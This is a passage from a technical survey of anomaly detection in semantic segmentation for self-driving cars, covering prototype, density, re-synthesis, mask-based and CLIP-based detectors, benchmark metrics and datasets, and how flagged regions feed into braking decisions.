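The cosine similarity s_k between a pixel's feature vector and the prototype of class k is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The anomaly score is 1 − max (s_k + 1)/2, so a pixel whose best cosine is 0.9 scores 0.05, and one whose best cosine is 0.2 scores 0.4. A pixel can match two prototypes well without either match lowering the other's score, whereas softmax splits the probability between the top two classes, giving about 0.5 each for logits such as (6, 6, 1).

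The cosine does not depend on the feature vector's length. With a prototype of (1, 0), the feature vectors (6, 0) and (1, 0) both have a cosine of 1, although an ordinary last layer with the same weights would give them logits of 6 and 1. Maximum logit and energy depend partly on this length. Fontanel and colleagues deliberately discard it because logits have no upper limit and it is hard to know what counts as a high one. The prototype method therefore loses information if length reflects familiarity, but removes noise if length mostly reflects something else, such as contrast.

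Replacing the last layer with class prototypes means retraining the network, but the method needs no stand-ins for unseen classes and adds almost no computation at run time. It assumes that an unfamiliar object's features point away from every prototype, but a rickshaw's features may lie close enough to the "car" prototype for the model to label it a car without flagging it.

A single reference vector says nothing about how much a class normally varies. Density methods add this information. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance,

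d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ is the average feature vector of a class and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how its features spread. Suppose that a class has only two features and that its pixels form a flat cloud, with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A pixel 2 units to the right of the average has a distance of 1, and a pixel 2 units above it has a distance of 4, although both are equally far away on the page. If the features follow a normal distribution, the surprise −log p equals d²/2 plus a constant, which makes the upper pixel about 1,800 times less likely than the one on the right.

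Real features may not follow a normal distribution, so some detectors instead store feature vectors from the training images and measure the distance from each pixel's feature vector to the nearest stored ones. This takes memory and a search for every pixel. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan and colleagues warn that the idea of a neighbourhood becomes meaningless when vectors have very many dimensions, as feature vectors usually do.

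Feature collapse limits all of these comparisons, because no measure of distance can separate a dog from the road if their features are the same. Under domain shift, the model is likely to make the opposite error and flag a known class as unseen, because the features of a car covered in snow may be far from those of every car in the training images.

### Repainting the image from its labels

If a network labels a dog "road" with complete confidence, most of the scores above will miss it. Re-synthesis tries to catch such mistakes by checking whether the labels can explain the image:

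1. The segmentation model produces a label map as usual.
2. A generator, a network trained to paint street scenes from label maps, produces a new image from the labels alone.
3. A comparison network looks for places where the new image differs from the photograph in a way that suggests a wrong label.
4. The detector gives those places high anomaly scores.

The generator draws asphalt wherever the label map has "road", so a dog mislabeled as road is missing from the new image, and the comparison network can detect the difference. The method should work better the more confidently the model makes this mistake, so it usefully complements confidence-based scores. The detector SynBoost combines both kinds of evidence.

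The comparison has to ignore many harmless differences, because a label map does not contain the colour of a car or the pattern of a shop front. Generators also make mistakes on familiar objects. Fontanel and colleagues show a scene in which the generator fails to reproduce the anomaly, as intended, but also misses the traffic lights, so the detector flags both.

Reconstruction methods miss an unfamiliar object if the image generated from its wrong label happens to resemble it. A loose slab of asphalt labelled "road" will be redrawn as asphalt, and a rickshaw labelled "car" will be redrawn as some kind of vehicle. These methods also require a generator and a comparison network to run alongside the segmentation model. Tian and colleagues consider this too slow for the computers inside cars and add that some versions need retraining whenever the segmentation model changes. A narrower method,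 JSR-Net, reconstructs only the drivable surface, which is easier to generate and is where most dangerous obstacles are.

### Regions that match no known class

A mask transformer proposes whole regions, whereas the methods so far start from each pixel's score. Mask2Former, the mask transformer that most recent detectors build on, starts with a set of learned vectors called queries, often 100. For each query, it produces a mask, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to that region. It also produces probabilities for the region's class, including one for "no known object".

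The network still uses softmax to choose a class for each region, but it computes the mask values independently, so they need not add up to 1 at each pixel. A pixel can therefore lie outside every mask, which an ordinary pixel-by-pixel model cannot represent. RbA ("rejected by all") and Mask2Anomaly both use this property, and both can also train with stand-in outliers.

Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023), in *Maskomaly*, apply the rule to an existing network without retraining it. If m_i is the value of mask i at a pixel and c_i is the highest probability of any known class for that mask, the rejection score is

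min over known-class masks of (1 − m_i · c_i)

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.95 in a mask that is "road" with probability 0.98. The product is 0.93, so the anomaly score is at most 0.07. If the pixel's best match is instead a value of 0.10 in the same mask, the score is 0.90.

Object boundaries cause false alarms here too, because two masks may both be uncertain where they meet. Maskomaly therefore lowers the anomaly score wherever two known-class masks overlap, even weakly. This removes many false alarms along kerbs and around cars, though it could presumably also hide a narrow unknown object between two regions of known classes.

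Ackermann and Sakaridis also noticed that some queries in a trained network tend to produce masks that cover anomalies, without being trained to. They find these queries by comparing masks with labelled anomalies in a small validation set. They then add an acceptance score, which is high wherever one of these masks has both a high value and a high probability of "no known object". The final score weights rejection at 60% and acceptance at 40%. The method needs no training on anomalies, but it needs some labelled anomalies to choose the queries.

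The extra computation is small. A simplified version without the border step took about half a millisecond per image on a graphics card. The full version, which was unoptimised and ran on an ordinary processor, took 182 milliseconds.

Region-based rejection relies on the network leaving a hole in its masks where an unfamiliar object stands. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that in images from the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, more than half of the anomalous pixels lay inside a mask for a known class. These objects are often small and far away, and a large, smooth road mask can easily cover them. The method is therefore likely to miss a small wooden box 50 metres ahead.

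Mu and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and add a second set of queries for anomalies only. To keep these queries away from ordinary background, they restrict them to parts of the image where every known class has a combined score below 0.9. This helps reduce false alarms, but if the original network gives an obstacle a score above 0.9 for road, the new queries cannot use the part of the image that shows it.

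### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Large models trained on web images have features that cover far more than 19 street classes. Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use these features to flag unfamiliar objects.

One of the simplest methods is by Nayal and colleagues. They take features from InternImage, a large vision model already adapted to Cityscapes, and use a standard algorithm to divide each image's features into five clusters. The detector flags a whole cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a maximum logit below 1.5. This way, it also flags parts of an object that look familiar on their own, such as an elephant's grey flank.

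Nayal and colleagues chose five clusters because most Cityscapes images contain four or five kinds of thing, which leaves room for something unexpected. This works for an elephant near the camera, but a small box will probably share a cluster with thousands of road pixels and never make up 30% of it. They present the method as an early and deliberately naive experiment.

#### A road outline and a text check

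Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, start from Maskomaly and add knowledge of where the road is. Their detector also uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web to measure how well a picture matches a description. It works without retraining the segmentation network:

1. Mask2Former produces its masks, and the detector computes an initial anomaly map in the same way as Maskomaly.
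2. The detector takes the mask of the 20th query, which in their network always covers the road, and keeps the pixels with a value above 0.5.
3. It traces the outline of this area and fills it in, which produces a solid road shape.
4. It subtracts the original road mask from the solid shape. What remains are holes, places inside the road's outline that the network did not recognise as road.
5. It cuts the image around each hole into a patch and asks CLIP to compare it with 19 descriptions of known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
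6. If CLIP gives one of these descriptions a probability above 0.8, the patch gets a low anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise it gets 0.99.

A tyre in the lane, for example, leaves a hole in the road mask, and none of the 19 descriptions should fit it well. A pedestrian also leaves a hole, but CLIP should match the patch to a description of a person, so the detector does not flag it. That is the right behaviour for a detector of unseen classes, but the car then depends on the segmentation model to label the pedestrian correctly.

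The text check reintroduces an earlier problem, because CLIP's probabilities also come from a softmax, which divides all the probability among the available classes. If those are only the 19 known classes, a rickshaw might score above 0.8 as a car. As a partial remedy, Yan and Elger suggest adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". An unknown object can then score highly on one of these instead of on a known class, provided that CLIP associates "unexpected" with the objects developers want to flag.

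The geometric method also misses the tyre if the road mask covers it completely, because there is no hole to examine. An object at the kerb may cut a notch in the road's edge instead of leaving a hole, and the traced outline would then follow the notch without filling it. The rule about the 20th query applies to one trained network, so another network would need its own rule.

Yan and Elger describe the framework as lightweight, but it has to run CLIP as a second model. If it checks each hole separately, the amount of computation grows with traffic, because every car or cyclist that hides part of the road can add a patch to check.

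#### Known classes described in words

He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, use CLIP to reduce false alarms on familiar backgrounds. A network that relies on visual similarity may flag an oddly shaped cloud or an unusually coloured tree, even though "sky" and "vegetation" still describe them well. The paper's method, VL-Anomaly, uses CLIP both in training and in the final score.

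For each of the 19 classes, they build a prompt from several learned vectors followed by the class name. CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, t_k. They then train an additional module to make the features of each pixel similar to the text vector of its correct class and less similar to the others:

−log [exp(sim(v, t_y)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(v, t_k)/τ)]

Here v is the pixel's feature vector, t_y is the text vector of the correct class, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a learned constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. This is essentially the loss that Fontanel and colleagues use for prototypes, except that the reference vectors come from text. A second loss of the same form applies to whole masks.

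At run time, the detector combines three measures of how well class k fits:

anomaly score = 1 − max_k (0.7 · confidence_k + 0.2 · text_k + 0.1 · image_k)

Confidence comes from the segmentation network's masks, text is the similarity between the pixel's features and the class's text vector, and image is CLIP's similarity between the whole photograph and that class. Suppose the network gives "sky" a confidence of 0.5 for a cloud and "road" a confidence of 0.5 for a dog. The text similarity is 0.8 for the cloud and 0.1 for the dog, and the image similarity is 0.3 for both classes. If no other class fits better, the cloud scores 0.46 and the dog 0.60, so a threshold between the two scores would flag only the dog.

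The image term is the same for every pixel, so it cannot locate anything by itself. It only makes classes that suit the whole scene more plausible everywhere. The score also depends mostly on the network's own confidence. If that confidence were 0.98 for the dog, the score would fall to about 0.26 despite the low text similarity.

He and colleagues also fine-tune the network with COCO objects as stand-ins for unseen classes, so the objections to outlier training apply to their method too. The method would also have difficulty with a shop mannequin lying in the road. A mannequin doesn't fit a written definition of a living person, but it looks like one and matches the word "person" well, so the detector would probably give it a low anomaly score. This mistake would be fairly harmless if the car then braked as it would for a pedestrian.

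Large models can make detectors slow. One system, S2M, turns anomaly scores into boxes and passes them to the Segment Anything Model to draw clean outlines. Mu and colleagues report that S2M takes 0.28 seconds per image, RbA 0.18 and their own single network 0.07. These times are only a rough guide because they come from different graphics cards, and the network by Mu and colleagues ran on the newest. At 45 mph, the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car travels about 5.6 metres in 0.28 seconds and 1.4 metres in 0.07.

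## How well the detectors work

Researchers test a detector by comparing its anomaly scores with outlines that people have drawn around every anomaly in a set of street photographs. Results on the standard tests have improved greatly since 2021. It is harder to tell how useful a detector would be in a car, because the tests measure accuracy on pixels more than on objects, and because anomalies are far more common in the test photographs than on real roads.

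### What the scores count

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels the detector flags. If an image contains 1,000 anomalous pixels and the detector flags 1,200 pixels, 900 of them correctly, precision is 75% and recall is 90%. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. A perfect detector has an AP of 100%.

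A detector that scores pixels at random gets an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the test set. That share is 14.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21, the two main sets in SegmentMeIfYouCan. An AP of 15.7% is therefore barely better than chance on RoadAnomaly21 but about fifty times better than chance on RoadObstacle21, so APs from different sets are not comparable.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% recall. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measures the share of normal pixels it also flags. Chan and colleagues include this number for safety reasons, since it shows how many false flags occur when the detector catches most anomalous pixels.

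Both measures can hide a missed small object. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant covering 100,000 pixels and a box covering 500. A detector that marks the whole elephant and none of the box has a recall of 99.5%. In RoadAnomaly21, the smallest anomaly covers 122 pixels and the largest 883,319, so the largest counts as much as 7,240 of the smallest. At the FPR95 threshold, a detector may miss 5% of the anomalous pixels, which is more than 600,000 pixels across the whole set, enough for hundreds of small objects.

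Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions, called components, and give each one the same weight whatever its size. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each real object, they divide the overlap with the detector's regions by the combined area of the object and every region that touches it. (They leave out pixels that correctly cover a neighbouring object.) If a detector marks 80 of a box's 100 pixels and 20 pixels of road around it, the result is 80/120, or 0.67. The object counts as found if the result is above a threshold such as 0.5.
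2. For each region that the detector marks, they compute the share of its pixels that lie on a real anomaly, here 0.8. A region at or below the threshold counts as a false alarm.
3. The F1 score combines the counts as 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms). They average it over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

The two kinds of score can give very different impressions. The network that Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk trained for high entropy on stand-in objects reached an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms. Some of the missed obstacles were partly marked, which might well be enough to make a car brake, but the network still missed 136 at the more lenient threshold of 0.25.

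The benchmark's standard procedure also uses information that a car would not have. It sets the pixel threshold at the value that gives the best F1 score on the test labels. It then deletes small predicted regions, below 500 pixels for anomalies and 50 for obstacles, and Chan and colleagues chose these limits with knowledge of the test objects. Without the deletion, the entropy network's false alarms on RoadObstacle21 rise from 158 to 758, while it misses the same 177 obstacles. Deleting specks looks like a good bargain, but the smallest obstacle in the set covers 18 pixels, so the rule would delete even a perfect outline of it. (Entrants can submit their own regions instead.)

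### The test sets

Most published results come from a few small datasets. The pixel shares below do not add up to 100% because the rest of each image is void.

| Test set | Images | Objects | Types of object | Anomalous pixels | Normal pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 100 | 165 | 7 | 0.23% | 81.13% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 26 | 13.83% | 82.17% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 31 | 0.12% | 39.08% |

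Fishyscapes LostAndFound is a relabelled selection from LostAndFound, and most of its objects are small. It also has 275 test images with hidden labels. Fishyscapes has other parts with pasted objects, and one of these periodically takes new objects from the web so developers cannot tune a detector to a fixed collection.

RoadAnomaly21 consists of web photographs from many countries. Each shows a different scene with at least one anomaly, such as an animal or an unusual vehicle. For RoadObstacle21, researchers placed objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them at various distances. The surfaces include gravel, bricks, wet asphalt and a cracked road surrounded by snow. Another 85 images show obstacles at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms.

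An older set, RoadAnomaly, has 60 web photographs of animals, abandoned tyres, waste containers, construction machinery and similar things. Its labels are public, whereas Chan and colleagues keep the labels of their two newer sets private and score submissions on their own server. They built one of the newer sets, RoadAnomaly21, by extending and relabelling RoadAnomaly, and only 68 of its 100 images are new. A developer who tunes a detector on the 60 public images has therefore probably tuned it on about a third of the images in RoadAnomaly21.

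### Progress since the first benchmarks

Each cell below gives AP followed by FPR95, both in per cent. Numbers are comparable only within a column. The figures come from Chan and colleagues; *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022); *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025); and the paper on training-free clustering by Laith Nayal and colleagues.

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly (60 images) | Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation |
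|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 20.6 / 68.4 | 6.0 / 45.6 |
| Entropy training (2020) | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | – | 41.3 / 37.7 |
| SynBoost (2021) | 56.4 / 61.9 | 71.3 / 3.2 | 38.2 / 64.8 | 60.6 / 31.0 |
| PEBAL (2021) | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 | 44.4 / 38.0 | 64.4 / 6.6 |
| RbA without stand-ins (2022) | 86.1 / 15.9 | 87.8 / 3.3 | 78.5 / 11.8 | 61.0 / 10.6 |
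| RbA with stand-ins (2022) | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 85.4 / 6.9 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| RbA with OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | 95.2 / 2.1 | – |
| Training-free clustering (2025) | – | – | 50.0 / 61.6 | – |

Softmax confidence did badly on every test. In RoadAnomaly21, the threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels also flagged 72% of the normal ones. Training on stand-in objects helped a lot, but the benefit didn't always carry over to other tests. PEBAL had the second-best AP in the Fishyscapes column and the worst in the RoadObstacle21 column, although both sets consist mostly of small objects on the road.

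OoDDINO is an add-on rather than a complete detector. It runs Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, and then applies different anomaly thresholds inside and outside the boxes that this model draws. Added to RbA, it cut false flags in every column where Liu and colleagues tested it. On RoadAnomaly21, however, AP fell from 90.9% to 85.6%, and the average overlap with real objects fell from 55.7% to 46.2%. On RoadObstacle21 the component F1 score rose from 60.9% to 89.9%. If the remaining errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, this would mean that the detector still missed about one obstacle in ten. (The scoring seems to have changed since 2021: the entropy network has an F1 score of 54.2% in the original benchmark paper and 48.5% in later tables.)

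Liu and colleagues report two different sets of results on RoadAnomaly21 with another base detector, RPL. Their main comparison gives an AP of 87.3% for OoDDINO with RPL and 83.4% for RPL alone, but their study of OoDDINO's separate parts gives 92.1% and 88.6%. The lower numbers are safer to use. The study of separate parts may have used the benchmark's public validation set, which has only ten images, because the test labels are private.

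#### Checking the October 2025 comparison

Laith Nayal and colleagues include a ranking of twelve entries on the 60-image set. OoDDINO is first, with an AP of 95.2% and an FPR95 of 2.1%, the same figures as in its original paper. RbA is second, at 90.3% and 4.9%, but the RbA paper reports 85.4% and 6.9%, as do Liu and colleagues. The higher score may come from a later version or a different network, but the ranking doesn't explain it.

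The ranking's labels are less reliable than most of its numbers. It marks PEBAL and SynBoost as training-free, but the same paper's text says PEBAL trains on stand-in outliers, and SynBoost also needs such data. Among the training-free methods, cDNP, which compares each pixel's features with stored features from training images, has an AP of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 9.8%, well ahead of the clustering method's AP of 50.0%. The clustering method beats PEBAL's AP of 45.1%, but it flags 61.6% of normal pixels at 95% recall, compared with 44.6% for PEBAL.

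#### How much comes from the segmentation network

Some of the progress since 2021 comes mostly from better segmentation networks, not from new ways of detecting anomalies. The RbA paper retrained PEBAL with Mask2Former, the region-based network that RbA uses. PEBAL's AP on the 60-image set rose from 44.4% to 79.0%, and its FPR95 fell from 38.0% to 7.2%. Even the negative maximum logit, which needs no anomaly training, reached an AP of 77.3% with this network. Replacing it with RbA's scoring rule, still without stand-ins, raised AP only to 78.5% but cut FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8%.

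A further experiment kept RbA's scoring rule but changed the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Without stand-ins, AP on the 60-image set ranged from 21.6% with an older convolutional backbone to 78.5% with a newer transformer. Fine-tuning on stand-ins raised these figures to 52.0% and 85.4%. A developer with an old segmentation model may therefore gain more by replacing it than by adding a better anomaly score. Rankings of detectors also partly reflect differences in their backbones.

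### What the scores mean when anomalies are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false flags, because there are so many normal pixels to flag by mistake. Consider a detector that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels and flags 2% of the normal ones. If a is the share of anomalous pixels in the images and n the share of normal pixels, its precision is

0.95a / (0.95a + 0.02n)

On RoadAnomaly21, with a = 13.83% and n = 82.17%, this gives 13.14 / 14.78, so about 89% of the flagged pixels are truly anomalous. On RoadObstacle21, with a = 0.12% and n = 39.08%, it gives 0.114 / 0.896, or about 13%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the pixel proportions in the photographs.

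Anomalies are much rarer in real driving than in either test set, where every photograph contains at least one. If only one image in 1,000 from a car's camera showed an obstacle like those in RoadObstacle21, and the rest showed empty road, then about one flagged pixel in 6,900 would actually be anomalous. Even that rate of obstacles is high, since a camera that records ten images a second would photograph one every 100 seconds.

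OoDDINO's FPR95 of 0.05% on RoadObstacle21 is much better than 2%. At that dataset's proportion of anomalous pixels, about 85% of the pixels it flags would be anomalous. If only one image in 1,000 contained an obstacle and the error rates stayed the same, that share would drop to about 0.6%.

These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because a car doesn't react to single pixels. Falsely flagged pixels are often scattered specks that software can delete, or they belong to one crack or puddle that the camera records many times. Component counts give a more direct estimate. The entropy network raised 158 false alarms on 327 images, which is about one for every two images, or five a second at ten images a second. Many would be repeats of the same alarm, and the roads in RoadObstacle21 are deliberately varied, so an ordinary street might produce fewer. But even one separate false alarm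 a minute would be 60 an hour, which would outnumber the real obstacles.

### Small and reused test sets

A high score on a few dozen types of object is weak evidence that a detector will find the thousands of types that might appear on a road. If a detector found all 31 types in RoadObstacle21, it could still miss up to about 9% of types elsewhere, by the usual 95% bound for zero failures in 31 trials. That bound assumes the 31 types are a random sample, but the researchers used objects they had available that might plausibly end up on a street.

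The web photographs have a different bias, towards objects that are large and easy to see, because somebody had to notice the animal or strange vehicle, photograph it and share the picture. An average anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 covers about 4% of its image, against 0.1% for an average obstacle in RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues warn that their datasets are far too small to represent every type of anomaly, and that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for deployment.

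Researchers also reuse public test images when they design their detectors. Nazir Nayal and colleagues compared design choices by their scores on the 60-image set. They chose to fine-tune only a few final layers on stand-ins because this gave an AP of 85.4%, compared with 76.0% for fine-tuning the whole network. They compared training lengths and the share of images with pasted objects in the same way, but these made less difference. Some of the 85.4% may therefore come from choosing settings that happen to suit those 60 images. RbA also scored well on RoadObstacle21, whose labels are private, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

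### Small and distant objects

A fast car has to detect obstacles while they are still far away, so they are small in the image. In an image 2,048 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a box 40 cm wide and high covers an area of about 200 pixels at 50 metres and about 50 pixels at 100 metres. The benchmark's standard procedure deletes obstacles smaller than about 50 pixels, so at 100 metres the box is already at the limit.

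Chan and colleagues divided the objects in each of their two sets into eight groups by size and measured how many each detector overlooked completely, without flagging even one pixel. Small objects made up a conspicuous share of the complete misses. The overlap with real objects also grew with their size. Those detectors are from 2021 or earlier, but newer ones still have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues measured how well OoDDINO's object detector placed its boxes, using a version of average precision for boxes on a scale from 0 to 1:

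| Test set | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly (60 images) | 0.495 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.465 | 0.850 | 0.870 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 0.455 | 0.850 | 0.865 |

The score for small objects is little more than half the score for large ones on all three sets. Boxes around small objects are harder to place exactly, so part of the gap may come from how detections are scored. Pixel scores on the same images can still be excellent, because the large objects contribute most of the pixels.

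### Unfamiliar roads, night and snow

A detector that compares pixels with the training images may treat an unfamiliar road surface as an anomaly. Chan and colleagues ran the same detectors on the original LostAndFound test images, after removing children and bicycles, and on RoadObstacle21. Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels in both sets, but RoadObstacle21 has a much wider range of surfaces than LostAndFound, which was recorded in clear weather with the Cityscapes camera setup.

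| Detector | LostAndFound, AP / FPR95 | RoadObstacle21, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 61.7 / 10.4 | 0.8 / 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 / 12.9 | 20.9 / 13.1 |
| Entropy training | 77.9 / 9.7 | 85.1 / 0.8 |

The feature density method estimates how common a pixel's features are in the training images. On RoadObstacle21 it raised more than 11,000 false alarms, about 34 per image. It would be practically useless on those roads, even though its results on LostAndFound look reasonable. The entropy network did better on the unfamiliar surfaces, perhaps because it learned from its stand-ins to ignore some harmless variation. Both the obstacles and the roads differ between the datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of domain shift. Photographing the same objects on both kinds of road would allow a better test.

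There is less evidence on how well detectors work in darkness and falling snow. Chan and colleagues left the 85 night and extreme-weather images out of their main results because they differed so much from Cityscapes. They also compared the detectors on nine kinds of scene, including night and snowstorms, and no detector performed consistently across all of them. The RbA and OoDDINO papers describe the obstacle test as having 412 images, which includes the 85 difficult ones. But the older detectors' scores in those papers are almost identical to their scores on the original 327 images, so it is unclear whether the difficult images count towards the results, and a score such as OoDDINO's 94.5% does not establish that a detector works at night.

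### Accuracy on known classes and speed

Training a network to detect anomalies can make it worse at its original task. Nazir Nayal and colleagues started from a Mask2Former model with a mean intersection over union of 82.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Fine-tuning lowered this to 75.3% with PEBAL and 80.3% with DenseHybrid. RbA left it almost unchanged at 82.2%, mainly because it retrains only 0.21% of the network's parameters. Chan and colleagues report that entropy training lowered the score of a different network from 90.3% to 89.3%.

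A loss of seven points could easily outweigh the benefit of detecting anomalies, since a car meets pedestrians and kerbs far more often than it meets a sofa in the road. The RbA result shows that developers can largely avoid this loss on images like the training data. The score for one class can still drop by more than the mean over all 19 classes, as happened with motorcycles when Chan and colleagues added people to a network's class list.

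Speed varies even more than accuracy. Chan and colleagues timed the early detectors on a workstation graphics card, including the segmentation step:

| Detector | Seconds per image | Distance travelled at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy training | 1.07 | 22 m |
| Softmax confidence | 1.17 | 24 m |
| SynBoost | 2.09 | 42 m |
| Feature density | 10.66 | 214 m |
| Repeated runs with random parts switched off | 19.68 | 396 m |
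| Mahalanobis distance | 63.60 | 1,279 m |

The detectors in the table use different segmentation networks, so their times are only a rough guide to how long each anomaly score takes to compute. Even the fastest took over a second, which is too slow for a car in traffic. Newer networks, such as the one by Mu and colleagues, are much faster, but their published times don't show how fast a detector would run on a vehicle's computer, which is less powerful and also runs other software. An add-on such as OoDDINO also needs a second large model alongside the segmentation network.

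### What no detector can guarantee

Some limits would remain even with better data and faster computers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether a training procedure that receives only examples of known classes can be guaranteed to produce a good detector. They call the problem learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest error that any detector in the chosen family could achieve. A single bound on the gap between these two errors must hold for every combination of known and unseen distributions under consideration.

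They prove that no procedure can meet this standard if every combination is allowed, except in the trivial case where the family offers no choice between flagging and not flagging. To see why, suppose some grey boxes look exactly like patches of asphalt. Boxes make up 1% of the patches with this appearance in town A and 99% in town B. The training images show only known classes, so they can be identical for both towns, in which case the procedure will produce the same detector for both.

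If that detector ignores these patches, it is wrong about 1% of them in town A and 99% in town B. If it flags them, the error rates are reversed. The best detector for each town is wrong only 1% of the time, but no single detector is that accurate in both towns, and more pictures of asphalt would not help.

Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for cases where known and unseen inputs never look the same, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors has limited complexity. To recognise a car it has not seen before, a detector has to treat inputs that fall between its training examples as cars. Without further assumptions, some of those inputs could belong to an unseen class.

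They also find conditions under which learning is possible:

- If the number of possible inputs is finite and known and unseen inputs never overlap, a sufficiently rich family of detectors will do. Digital images technically meet the first condition, but there are so many that it hardly helps. The number of possible colour images of 1,280 by 720 pixels has more than six million digits.
- If only finitely many distributions of known inputs are possible, learning is possible exactly when one detector can come close to the best result against every unseen distribution that might accompany each of them. The two towns violate this condition because they require opposite decisions.
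- If known and unseen inputs together fill a fixed region fairly evenly, and some detector of limited complexity can separate them perfectly, then the places in the region where known inputs never occur must belong to unseen ones. A training procedure can use this to learn where to raise a flag.

The third condition suggests why stand-in objects can help, since they amount to an assumption about where unseen objects may lie. Nobody can check that COCO objects or generated penguins cover the whole region that matters on a road, but they can be useful without covering it perfectly. Although the theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible unseen distribution, a detector could still work well on the objects a particular fleet is likely to meet. A developer would have to measure this on that fleet's roads.

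## From a flagged region to a safe action

A detector's grid of anomaly scores has no effect on the car until other software uses it. That software has to group the flagged pixels into objects, track each object across frames, estimate whether the car will hit it, and choose an action. If one of these steps fails, the car may drive on as though the detector had flagged nothing. A single warning for the whole image would skip most of these steps, but it wouldn't locate the hazard, so the car could only drive more cautiously overall. Zhao and colleagues therefore value pixel-level detection for the "targeted control actions" it allows.

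### From pixels to an object in the lane

The simplest way to find objects is to apply a threshold and join neighbouring flagged pixels. This may split a tyre into three fragments or merge a flock of sheep into one large object, which is a problem if one sheep moves away from the rest. To test how well methods separate objects, Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled three older test sets object by object. Ilyas and colleagues report that UGainS, which builds objects from pixel-level uncertainty, had an AP of 8.1% for whole objects on the relabelled road obstacle images, while their own best detector, which draws boxes directly, reached 57.6%.

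*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) ranks RbA first on RoadObstacle21 by pixel AP, but RbA's F1 score for whole objects is only 57.4%. A method with a lower pixel AP has the best F1 score in the paper's list, 78.4%.

That method, from *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024), works in the opposite order. The Segment Anything Model first divides the image into segments, and the detector then decides whether each segment looks more like free road or an obstacle. The method misses small objects that never become separate segments. This probably explains why, on LostAndFound, it has the best F1 score in the survey but an FPR95 of 100%, which amounts to flagging the entire road.

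Next, the software uses the car's motion to predict where each region should appear in the following frame, and matches it with a region found there. A real object grows steadily in the image as the car approaches, while a reflection on wet asphalt may flicker or move. Testing this requires video rather than single photographs, so *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) compares nine image-based and two video-based methods on four video datasets, and scores whole videos as well as pixels and objects.

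The car also needs to know how far away the object is. With a single camera on a flat road, the distance is

d = h · f / y

where h is the height of the camera, f its focal length in pixels, and y how many pixels below the horizon the object touches the road. For a camera 1.4 m high with a focal length of 1,774 pixels, an object 100 m away touches the road about 25 pixels below the horizon. If the car pitches by 0.2 degrees and the software does not correct for it, the horizon shifts by about 6 pixels and the estimate becomes 80 m or 133 m. Lidar and radar avoid this problem because they measure distance directly.

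Most objects near a road are not in the car's way. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) labels the objects in a simulated driving dataset as harmful or harmless to the car, and only 12,621 of its 226,603 training labels, about one in 18, are "harmful". These are familiar objects, but if the ratio is similar for unfamiliar ones, a system that braked for every flagged object would mostly brake for objects it would have passed safely.

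Once an object is in the car's path, slowing down has little downside and gives the sensors more time. Steering around the object keeps the car moving but requires free space beside it, and the label map that shows this space comes from the same model that cannot label the object. A remote employee may be able to identify the object, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m every second the employee spends looking at the picture, so remote help mostly suits a car that has already slowed or stopped.

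### When braking is worth it

Suppose the car has to choose between braking hard and driving on. Let p be the probability that the flagged region is a real hazard, meaning something in its path that it must not hit. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of braking for nothing. The car should brake when

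p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

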